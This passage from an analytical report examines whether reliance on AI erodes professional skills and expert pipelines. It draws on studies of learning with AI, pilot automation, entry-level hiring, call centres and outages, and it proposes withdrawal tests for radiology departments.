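*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in the other direction. In one experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on clear business writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practised alone and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI. Those who had practised with AI typed far less during practice but wrote better letters afterwards. On average, they did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The advantage was just as large a day later, when 87% of participants came back for another test.

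In a separate experiment, practising with AI also taught people more than feedback from professional editors did, though by a smaller margin. In another, people who only looked at a letter that the AI had improved learned as much as people who worked with the tool. Lira and colleagues conclude that people learned from the AI's examples. They had asked 150 other people to predict the result of the first experiment, and nearly two-thirds expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI.

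The results differ from those in mathematics and programming partly because the AI replaced practice that taught people little. In the cover letter experiment, people who practised alone did no better the next day than people who had not practised, so the AI group lost very little by putting in less effort. Solving equations or hunting for errors teaches a great deal, and people miss that learning when an AI does the work. A finished letter is also an example people can learn from, unlike the bare answer to an equation. The experiment covered one session and a skill that people can improve in minutes, so it does not show how years of using AI to write letters would affect that skill.

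Other studies have found neither gain nor loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites work by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people while they used it but had no detectable effect on their later performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using an AI assistant did about as well in an unaided test as people who had never had the assistant. Harm to learning is therefore common but avoidable, and depends on whether the AI replaces the part of the work that people learn from.

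### What airline pilots kept

Hardly anyone has used modern AI for more than a few years, but airline pilots have worked with autopilots and flight computers for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots, including those who said they seldom practised, could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had much more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

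The study had no baseline from before the pilots used automation and no comparison group, so it cannot prove that they had once been better. But research on other skills shows a similar pattern. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined 189 results from 53 papers on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, so the typical person did worse than about 92% of people had done at the start of the break. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on mental ones, and less on tasks that depend on speed than on those that depend on accuracy.

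Much of that research followed people who had just learned a skill and then stopped using it completely, so the figure probably exaggerates the loss for a doctor with 20 years' experience who still does some of the work. The difference between physical and mental tasks is more worrying, because AI takes over mental work in which accuracy matters, and people lose those skills fastest.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to stress manual flying in training. That advice protects pilots' ability to control the aircraft, which Casner and colleagues found mostly intact a year later. Hand-flying alone may do little for navigation and fault-finding, which had suffered more, because pilots can do it with the map display on. Professions that use AI could make the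 same mistake. A radiologist who spends an hour a week marking shadows by hand, on cases the AI has already sorted by urgency, gets no practice at deciding which patient needs attention first.

### How quickly skill returns

None of these studies measured how long people took to get a lost skill back. A long-standing line of memory research offers some hope. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed himself learning them again. In *Memory* (1885) he expressed the benefit of having learned a list before as

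saving = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

A month after Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, he could no longer recite them, but relearning them took about a fifth less time than learning them had. People can therefore keep traces of a skill that an ordinary test does not detect, so testing them on their first day without AI can make the skill look more lost than it is.

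Savings mean that relearning a skill takes less time than learning it did, but it can still take a long time. If a radiologist took five years to become an expert and later relearned with a saving of 80%, recovery would still take a year. The saving should be much larger for a well-practised professional skill than for nonsense syllables, but nobody has measured it in professionals who have worked with AI for years.

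The fact that one person can quickly relearn a skill today is also poor evidence that a whole profession could do so ten years from now. Everyone would be relearning at once, and the colleagues who could have corrected their mistakes might have retired, as with Fogbank.

Pedersen and colleagues may already have some of the missing evidence. They published an average for each doctor over the whole period after the AI was removed, which would hide a dip in the first few weeks. They could compare each doctor's first 20 colonoscopies without AI with the later ones. Thirteen doctors would provide at most 260 early colonoscopies, enough to reveal a large dip but probably not one of five or six points.

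### A worked test for radiologists

A health service that is about to introduce AI for chest X-rays could measure both the loss and the relearning of skills with 120 experienced radiologists. It would randomly choose 60 to get the AI first, and the other 60 would wait 14 months. The wait would cost little extra if the service already planned to introduce the system in stages.

In each test, every radiologist reads 100 archived X-rays under supervision, without AI and within a fixed time. Half of the X-rays show an abnormality that later examinations confirmed. Using archived images avoids the main weakness of the Polish study, because both groups see the same cases and the right answers are known. Each test uses new images, and the researchers rotate the sets among the doctors so that one hard set cannot distort a whole round. The main score is the share of abnormal X-rays that a doctor finds.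 The researchers also count false alarms, since a doctor could find every abnormality by flagging every image. Given the pilots' results, a separate part of the test should have the doctors decide which patients to see first, and should include some faulty images for them to notice.

| When | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Test, then begin using AI | Test, then carry on without AI |
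| Month 12 | Test, then stop using AI for eight weeks | Test |
| 2, 4 and 8 weeks later | Test | Test |

During the eight weeks, a second doctor checks the AI group's work so that patients do not bear the risk. The radiologists also learn the confirmed diagnoses as these come in, because they would learn little from practice without feedback. The comparison group takes every test too, so that improvement from getting used to the tests is not mistaken for recovery.

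The number 120 comes from a rough calculation. Suppose radiologists find about 80% of abnormal X-rays. With 50 abnormal images per test, luck alone gives the change in one doctor's score a standard deviation of about 8 points. If doctors' real changes also differ by about 6 points, the total is √(8² + 6²) = 10. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of 60 is then

1.96 × 10 × √(2/60) ≈ 3.6 points

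A test of this size would detect a true loss of five percentage points, or one more missed abnormality in every 20, about four times in five. The health service should agree before the test starts that a loss this large would matter. Otherwise people will be tempted to choose the threshold after seeing the result.

| Extra loss in the AI group | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.4 points at month 12 | No sign of trouble: a loss of five points is unlikely |
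| 1.4 to 3.6 points at month 12 | Unclear: test more doctors |
| More than 3.6 points, but less than 1.4 by week 4 | Rustiness: regular unaided practice may be enough |
| More than 3.6 points, and still so at week 8 | Trouble: the loss lasts, and nobody yet knows for how long |
| The same loss each year, but slower recovery | Trouble, even though the yearly scores look stable |

The cut-off of 1.4 is the five-point limit minus the margin of error. It prevents a small or noisy study from being treated as good news merely because it found no statistically significant loss. Some results would not be cause for concern. If both groups decline equally, something other than AI is responsible. If radiologists do better with AI than without it, that shows only that the AI works. If they read more slowly on the first morning without AI but are back to normal by the second week, the service has learned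 how much cover it would need during an outage.

Trainees need their own test because they have no earlier skill to lose. A study could randomly assign them to spend their first year either reading X-rays before seeing the AI's answer or having the answer on screen from the start. Both groups would take the same exam without AI at the end of the year.

The yearly comparison becomes harder once the waiting group also has AI, and a service that already uses AI everywhere can no longer measure a baseline from before its adoption. It can still choose radiologists at random to work without AI one day a week and test them against colleagues who keep using it as usual. If the first group begins to score higher, the others have skill to regain, and the rate at which the gap grows gives an estimate of how fast they could relearn it. This test needs doctors who can still judge a reading made without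 AI, so a service should start it while it still has such doctors.

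## Counting the experts and those training to replace them

The number of people who start training now will largely determine whether a health service still has doctors in 20 years who can judge a scan without AI. Counting today's doctors gives little warning of a shortage, because their number starts to fall only years after the number of new trainees does.

### A profession of 1,000

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, each of whom trains for ten years and then works for 30. About 33 retire each year, 33 newly qualified people replace them, and about 333 more are in training. Today the profession halves its intake of trainees to about 17 a year.

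The number of experts holds steady for ten years, because everyone who qualifies in that time has already started training. After that, 33 still retire each year but only 17 qualify, so the number falls by about 17 a year until it reaches 500 in year 40.

| Year | Experts if intake stays halved | Experts if intake recovers in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 917 | 917 |
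| 25 | 750 | 750 |
| 40 | 500 | 750 |
| 55 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the last column, the profession notices the problem in year 15, after losing 83 experts, and goes back to taking 33 trainees a year. The first full-sized group qualifies in year 25, by which time the loss has reached 250. The number of experts then holds steady, because 33 retire and 33 qualify each year. It begins to rise in year 40, when the smaller groups start to retire.

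To recover faster, the profession would have to take on more trainees each year than it did originally. Getting back to 1,000 experts by year 35 would require about 58 trainees a year from year 15. By year 25, there would be 1.3 experts to teach each trainee, compared with three at the start.

Headcount can also hide a loss of unaided skill. Suppose intake never falls, but everyone who starts training from today learns only with AI. The profession keeps its 1,000 experts, but the number who can work without AI drops by 33 a year from year 10 and reaches zero in year 40. The older experts can mask this loss for a while, since their training helps them get good results from AI, as Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* points out.

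### Entry-level jobs in the United States

Employment of people in their early twenties is a rough measure of how many newcomers are entering occupations across the economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, track it with records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

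Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

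The study first appeared in August 2025 with a headline figure of 13%, and a later version gave 16%. Those figures came from a statistical model that allowed for changes at each firm, whereas the 19% is a simple comparison of growth rates. By that comparison, the gap went from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, so it has widened more slowly than a rise from 13% to 19% would suggest.

The study is especially relevant to training because the gap comes from hiring. Young people in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022, but employers took on fewer newcomers. A change like this can fail to show up in unemployment figures, and *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effect on the US labour market may be appearing as slower hiring.

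Job losses are also largest where people use AI to do a task for them. Where they use it more as an aid, employment is flat or rising, particularly among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may replace the kind of knowledge that courses and textbooks teach and make tacit knowledge more valuable. If so, employers will want more people with tacit knowledge while hiring fewer of the beginners who would have acquired it.

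### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim AI caused the gap. It could also reflect the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, or cutbacks at technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work may also have made beginners harder to train. The researchers tested these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records back to 2018.

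| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers had argued that rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why it would fall among beginners in particular. Overhiring doesn't explain much either, since the gap is only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded.

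Education is a more serious objection, because allowing for it halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. The result is hard to interpret because the jobs most exposed to AI also employ the most graduates. If something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is replacing what graduates learned at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

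*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises another doubt, about timing, and the payroll data partly support it. Employment of young people in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to other jobs early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier rise, but that reversal was complete by November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and the decline continued for more than three years.

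The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which are larger than the average US firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's large American Community Survey, and the survey figure could be due to chance. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference.

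Other studies find little or no effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes a similar result from Yale's Budget Lab in June. These findings are compatible with a fall in employment among beginners, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. A profession could stop recruiting for several years before its total employment changed much.

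Studies that look at young workers separately tend to find a decline. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, and finds that the number of workers under 30 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 8% over three years, mainly because fewer people entered. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites research by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum in which firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. Those firms may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners, which weakens the comparison.

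The evidence therefore supports a real fall in entry-level hiring in exposed US jobs, though its size is uncertain. AI is a plausible partial cause. For the future supply of experts, the cause matters mainly because it affects how long the fall will last. A slump caused by interest rates also leaves a gap in the profession, but it should end when rates come down. If the profession of 1,000 experts had a permanent 9% fall in intake, it would have 910 experts in year 40. With an 18% fall, it would have 820. Either loss would be much smaller than the one in the worked example, and neither would reduce the number of experts during the first ten years.

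### Call centres

Call centres are a useful contrast because their staff train quickly and leave quickly. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put the world's call centre workforce at 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show headcount lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

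In the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, the industry association reported that employment in the sector rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, and expected 1.73 million in 2026 (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). Its figures include other outsourced office work as well as call centres, and it has an interest in showing that AI has not harmed the industry.

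Both sets of figures could be right, because work may be moving to the Philippines while shrinking worldwide. AI may be helping it to move. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that firms can buy labour abroad more easily when software helps people work across languages. The Straits Times adds that industry totals cannot isolate the effect of AI, because employment might have grown faster without it.

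The call centre workforce could probably recover quickly if companies needed it again. *AI shakes up the call center industry*, from Value the Markets, cites a McKinsey estimate that about half of customer service agents leave within a year. If that rate applied in the Philippines, the industry would have to recruit about 800,000 people a year to stay the same size. An industry that can recruit that many people can also expand quickly. The forum post *Where will call center workers go* mentions a few companies that dismissed their agents and rehired them soon afterwards.

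Those companies acted while the former staff were still nearby and other call centres were still running. Revelio Labs found that half of the call centre workers who change occupation in middle-income countries go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Many might come back if offered their old wage, so a 5.3% fall in call centre staff is much less worrying than the same fall in trainee radiologists. Supervisors, trainers and the few people who know how to handle unusual complaints would be harder to replace than agents, but neither Revelio's total nor the Philippine one shows how many supervisors and trainers remain.

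### Why firms may train too few people

Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $40,000 a year. The trainee does routine work worth $50,000 and takes up $10,000 of senior lawyers' time, so the training pays for itself. Then an AI system becomes available that can do the same work for $5,000. The trainee's work is now worth only $5,000 to the firm, so the training costs it $45,000 a year. The firm might accept that if it could be sure of keeping the trainee for 30 years, but a rival can hire the trained lawyer without paying for the training.

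Economists usually reply that trainees can pay for their own training by accepting a lower salary. In this example, the trainee would have to work for nothing and pay the firm $5,000 a year. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, concludes that markets will automate too much early-career work when trainees cannot afford such terms. This automation raises output at once, but the economy may grow more slowly later because fewer people acquire tacit knowledge.

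Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, argue that even a trainee who offered to take a pay cut could not solve the problem. In their model, people learn from the whole range of work that firms leave to humans:

learning rate = δ × (all tasks − automated tasks)

where δ is how much people learn from each task. No single worker's pay cut is large enough to change what a firm automates, and no single firm affects how fast people learn across the industry, so neither takes learning into account.

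If people learn a lot on the job, the model can have two steady states with the same technology. In one, workers learn quickly and want to keep learning before they move into management. Firms therefore have to offer much higher pay to attract managers, and they pay workers less. Low wages lead firms to automate less, which leaves people more tasks to learn from. In the other state, workers learn slowly, their wages are higher relative to managers', and firms automate most of the work.

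In a simplified version of the model, with illustrative values, the possible learning rates solve

1 + ln q = L/1.5 + ln(1 − L)/3

where *q* is the price of AI in suitable units and *L* is the learning rate divided by the rate at which people leave the workforce. The right side rises and then falls as *L* grows, so two learning rates can fit the same price. If the average career lasts 40 years, skill grows each year by the following amounts:

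| Price of AI | Slow-learning state | Fast-learning state |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price (q = 0.387) | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 3% lower | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 5% lower | 0 | 2.0% |

Afrouzi and colleagues describe two states. Cheaper AI speeds up learning in one and ends it in the other, which they call a "human-capital trap". Profits are about the same in both states, and pay for a given level of skill is higher in the trap, so neither profits nor starting salaries would reveal it. The researchers recommend taxing the profits from automation and subsidising spending on new kinds of work at the same rate. A tax on all AI could backfire, because managers also use AI to create tasks that beginners learn from.

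The model cannot show which state a real economy is in, and it rests on the assumption that people learn only by doing the work. But it explains why a firm could make sensible decisions every year and still contribute to a shortage.

A firm may also neglect skills because its managers expect to leave before the loss matters. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) studies the trade-off between higher productivity now and the erosion of workers' skill. In the trap, workers end up worse off over their lives than they would have been without AI. This happens when whoever decides how to use AI looks less far ahead than the worker does, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker.

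*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument from one worker to all of a firm's juniors. In its model, AI raises output and lowers the wage bill whether or not the juniors keep learning, so the firm's accounts look the same either way. The paper proposes testing juniors periodically without AI and using the results to estimate how long the firm would need to rebuild their skill.

Economists disagree about whether any of this is a market failure. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models an economy in which automating junior work lowers people's earnings early in their careers and raises them later. Fewer people then choose careers that require long experience, and output can fall in the long run if the automation saved little money. In the model, no policy could prevent this without making somebody worse off, such as the people who benefit during the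 transition. That result matters for deciding who should bear the cost of training, but the supply of experienced workers still falls, and society may need them in an outage.

### Could AI train experts faster?

The best evidence that AI helps beginners comes from customer support. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a field study in which an AI assistant raised productivity, with novices gaining much more than experienced agents. The researchers think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. On average, agents solved 15% more problems per hour, according to The Straits Times. Employers have more reason to hire beginners who become useful sooner.

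People made these gains while using AI, and earlier experiments showed that such results can be a poor guide to what people can do without it. AI could still shorten training if schools and employers designed it for that purpose. For example, a trainee radiologist who might see a rare tumour twice a year in ordinary work could practise on 50 archived cases in a week and get an explanation of every mistake.

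Faster training would do little to offset a smaller intake. Suppose that AI cuts training in the profession of 1,000 from ten years to seven, and that people still retire at the same age. Each expert then works for 33 years instead of 30. With intake halved, the profession would settle at 550 experts instead of 500. The main benefit would come if intake were later raised again, because the new experts would be ready after seven years instead of ten.

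AI may also create new ways to become an expert. Philippine outsourcing firms report new jobs such as training and supervising AI systems, and The Straits Times recommends paid apprenticeships to replace the simple tasks that recruits used to learn from. Employers would still need to test whether people trained in these ways can do the underlying work without AI.

### Which figures to collect

Employment by age is one of five kinds of data that would show whether a profession is replacing its experts. It is the easiest of the five to get for the United States, where the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes monthly figures by age and exposure to AI.

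| Data | What it can show | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| First-job hiring | A fall in intake within months | A recession looks the same, and many people hired never become experts |
| Training places | How many experts could qualify in future | Places may stay empty, or trainees may drop out |
| Number of teachers | How fast a profession could expand its intake | Teachers on the list may have no time to teach, or may have trained with AI themselves |
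| Age of experts | How many will soon retire | It changes late, and people can postpone retirement |
| Hours of unaided practice | Whether trainees learn to work without AI | Few employers record it, and easy cases count as much as hard ones |

The age profile of experts is of limited use as a warning because it changes slowly. In the worked example, the share of experts within ten years of retirement is a third at the start, still a third in year 10, and 40% only in year 20. By the time the average maintainer is over 60, as in the Defense Department's old contract system, the intake of beginners must have been low for a long time.

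A profession can combine the first two kinds of data with its retirement forecasts by taking the number of people who start training this year, subtracting those expected to drop out, and dividing the result by the number of experts due to retire in the year the trainees qualify. In the example, this ratio drops from 1 to 0.5 as soon as intake halves, ten years before the number of experts begins to fall.

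A ratio below 1 can be acceptable, because a profession may need fewer people than it used to. The right target depends on how many experts the profession would need if AI stopped working. If 700 could keep essential services going, a ratio of 0.7 would be enough for the profession of 1,000, provided that the people it trains can do the job without AI.

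## Testing whether an institution could stop using AI

A profession can't say that 700 experts could keep essential services going unless it knows which services are essential and how much each expert could do without AI. Testing individual skill gives only part of the answer. An institution can find out more by switching off its AI for a fixed period and measuring what happens.

### Mapping the work

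The institution first lists every task that uses AI, including AI inside products that it bought for other reasons. Staff then write down how long each task could wait, what they would use instead, and what might stop the substitute from working. For the hospital department in the earlier example, part of the list might look like this:

| Task | Longest safe wait | Substitute | Possible problem |
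|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the urgent scans | 1 hour | A doctor looks through the queue | The booking system sends images only to the AI |
| Reading urgent scans | 1 day | The department's own doctors | Too few are in practice |
| Reading routine scans | 2 weeks | A neighbouring hospital | It uses the same AI |
| Translating for patients | None | Telephone interpreters | The interpreting firm relies on AI too |

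The hospital then needs two kinds of test. In a supplier test, it switches off its usual AI product but may use another supplier's. In a withdrawal test, it works without any AI. A department that passes the supplier test in an afternoon could still fail the withdrawal test badly.

### Ten days without AI

Suppose that 120 of the department's 300 daily scans are urgent, and that the hospital runs a withdrawal test for ten working days in years one, three and five. The doctors read the urgent scans first. An outside firm reads whatever they cannot reach, so that no patient waits longer, but the hospital counts those scans as unread. A simple score is

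cover = scans read per day without AI / urgent scans per day

If cover falls below 1, some urgent patients would have waited too long in a real outage.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Scans per day with AI | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Scans per day without AI, first week | 200 | 144 | 90 |
| Scans per day without AI, second week | 200 | 160 | 102 |
| Cover in the first week | 1.67 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
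| Unread scans after ten days | 1,000 | 1,480 | 2,040 |
| Time to clear them afterwards | 7 weeks | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |

The last row assumes that once the AI is back on, the department can read 330 scans a day with some overtime, 30 more than arrive. On that assumption, a two-week outage would disrupt the hospital for months, even in year one.

The hospital's cover fell by 0.47 between year one and year three, to 1.20. At that rate it will fall below 1 in about ten months, which is long enough to arrange help from another hospital but far too short to train a radiologist. If the hospital had run only the year-three test, it would probably not have been worried by a cover of 1.20.

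The second week shows how quickly the doctors relearn. In year three, each doctor goes from 18 scans a day back to the original 20. In year five, each goes from 15 to only 17, so the hospital would need a longer test to learn when, or whether, they return to 20.

The test needs a separate limit on errors, because doctors could get through more scans by reading carelessly. A second doctor can reread a random sample of the scans, and the department fails if it missed more abnormalities than the limit the hospital set beforehand. If doctors miss about one abnormality in five, a sample of 200 abnormal scans is enough to estimate the miss rate to within about six percentage points. The hospital also needs a rule for ending the test early, such as switching the AI back on if any urgent patient waits more than a day.

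The tests are comparable only if they run for the same length of time, in the same season and with the same notice. The hospital should also calculate cover with and without outside help, because an agreement to borrow four doctors could raise the year-five score back above 1 while the department's own ability kept shrinking.

People can get through a short test by putting work off. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked frequent users in South Korea to go four working days without language models and analysed the diaries of the ten who did. Some postponed or dropped tasks, and some accepted lower standards in their writing. They often underestimated how long work would take, and some avoided asking colleagues for help because they feared being a burden. One student would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had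 been due that week.

The participants were heavy users, mostly students, so the study cannot show how common such problems are. It does suggest that an institution should count postponed work as undone, compare the work's quality with its usual standard, and choose the dates itself instead of letting teams pick a quiet week. The test may also have benefits, since some participants found people more helpful than the AI, and several understood their own work better after doing it themselves.

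### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Few institutions have published tests like these, but government bans and technical faults have sometimes cut off access to AI. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing programmers there with others in Austria, France and Spain, using records from the code-sharing site GitHub for more than 36,000 people. On a typical day, about 23% of them produced some output. Over the first four working days of the ban, that share rose by an estimated 0.6 percentage points in Italy (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 2.1). The share who closed an issue, such as a reported bug, fell by about a third, though only from 1.4% to 1.0%.

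Less experienced users, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky identified by their newer accounts, were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days and had more of their proposed changes accepted into projects. The ChatGPT of 2023 gave many wrong answers to programming questions, so beginners may have lost time on them. The researchers also could not rule out that ChatGPT had simply been a distraction.

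A longer comparison gave a different result. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4% and the use of programming languages new to the user by 8.4%.

The two studies used different comparison countries and measures, but the length of time each covered may explain much of the gap between their results. Programmers without AI can spend a few days on work they already know how to finish, then run into difficulty when they reach something unfamiliar. A one-day withdrawal test could miss that difficulty entirely.

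The choice of measure can also change the result. The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian users' software releases fell for two working days and then recovered. The later version, which replaced it, used broader measures of output and found no overall fall. An institution should therefore choose both its measure and its pass mark before the test.

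Italy's ban blocked only ChatGPT. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which completes code, and searches for ways around the block jumped. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so hardly anyone could have forgotten how to program because of it. The Italian figures are most useful as a baseline from before deep dependence was possible. If a similar ban today cut output by 40%, the comparison would suggest how much dependence had grown, although the larger drop could also reflect that today's tools do far more of the work.

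### What outages can measure

Outages are shorter than bans, but they happen often and without warning. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that US share trading fell while ChatGPT was down. The study covered eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Trading volume was about 10% below its usual level. The decline began only after about half an hour, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news rather than to place orders.

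A drop in trading during a ChatGPT outage does not show that investors were unable to work without it, because some may have chosen to wait an hour for it to return. To tell whether they were unable to work or just waiting, researchers would need an outage long enough that waiting became expensive.

More recent outages have affected many more people, but the published figures mostly describe the services and not the work that people lost:

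- Amazon's cloud service failed for about 15 hours on 20 October 2025 and disrupted thousands of websites and apps. A fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude on 18 November.
- ChatGPT drew about 68,000 problem reports on 2 December 2025, the largest single disruption in the comparison by ICT Business, *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude drew 314,996 over the first three months of 2026.
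- On 9 April 2026, a bug in GitHub's coding agent delayed about 84% of requests for new sessions. GitHub (2026) reported waits of up to 54 minutes, compared with the usual 15 to 40 seconds.
- Several GitHub services went down for more than seven hours later in 2026, because equipment in one data centre could not cope with record traffic, as Engadget reported in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*.

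The number of complaints during an outage depends on how many people use the service and how annoyed they are, so it doesn't show whether they kept working. The 90% figure in NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* came from a startup founder's remark about an outage in February 2026, and nobody had measured it.

Employers could estimate their dependence on AI from records they already have. A software company could compare the work its teams finished during an outage of their AI service with what they finished during the same hours in other weeks, and with the work of teams that used a different service. After ten outages, it would have an estimate at almost no cost.

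Outages will become less useful as tests as AI services become more reliable. The typical daily number of problem reports about ChatGPT nearly halved between April 2025 and April 2026, according to ICT Business. With fewer outages, institutions get fewer accidental tests and people get less practice at coping, so planned tests become more important.

### Removing one supplier from the US government

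In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. The removal that followed is one of the best-documented cases of a large institution giving up an AI supplier.

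| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The president gives the order, and the Pentagon gets six months to comply |
| 6 March | A Pentagon memo sets a deadline of 2 September |
| 2 April | A second memo moves the deadline to 29 September |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90% of the work on classified systems has moved |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

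Breaking Defense (2026) obtained the second memo and traced how the deadline slipped. The BBC's report, which Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), came just over seven months after the order and more than five weeks after the original deadline. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the delay arose because Claude was built into several systems.

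Civilian agencies moved much faster. Defense One (2026) reported that the State Department told staff to stop using one set of Claude tools by 6 March, a week after the order. At the Treasury, about 100 engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding, and a spokesman told FedScoop that the move to alternatives had "proceeded easily".

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that changing the model on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. A contractor quoted by Air Force Times said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The whole removal took about half that time, so the people who sell and maintain such systems may overestimate how hard the systems are to replace.

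A map of tasks and substitutes would have exposed the weakness earlier. Claude had until recently been the only AI model the Pentagon allowed in classified settings, and one official told Fortune (2026) that realising this was a "whoa moment" for the leadership. According to CBS News, the March memo allowed exemptions only for critical activities where "no viable alternative exists". The number of exemptions would be a good measure of dependence on the supplier, if the Pentagon published it.

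The seven months don't measure how long it would take the Pentagon to stop using AI, because it replaced Claude with other models. The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that staff at the State Department and the health department also switched to rival chatbots. Dependence on AI may even have grown during the removal. The Pentagon ended the year with more AI suppliers, and staff in at least one office had less practice working without AI. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official there who refuses to look at work until staff have put it through AI at least once.

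### What existing rules require

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit plan for each outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. Firms must identify alternatives, work out how to move their data and services to another provider or bring them in-house, and test the plan. They must also consider whether too much of their work depends on one supplier.

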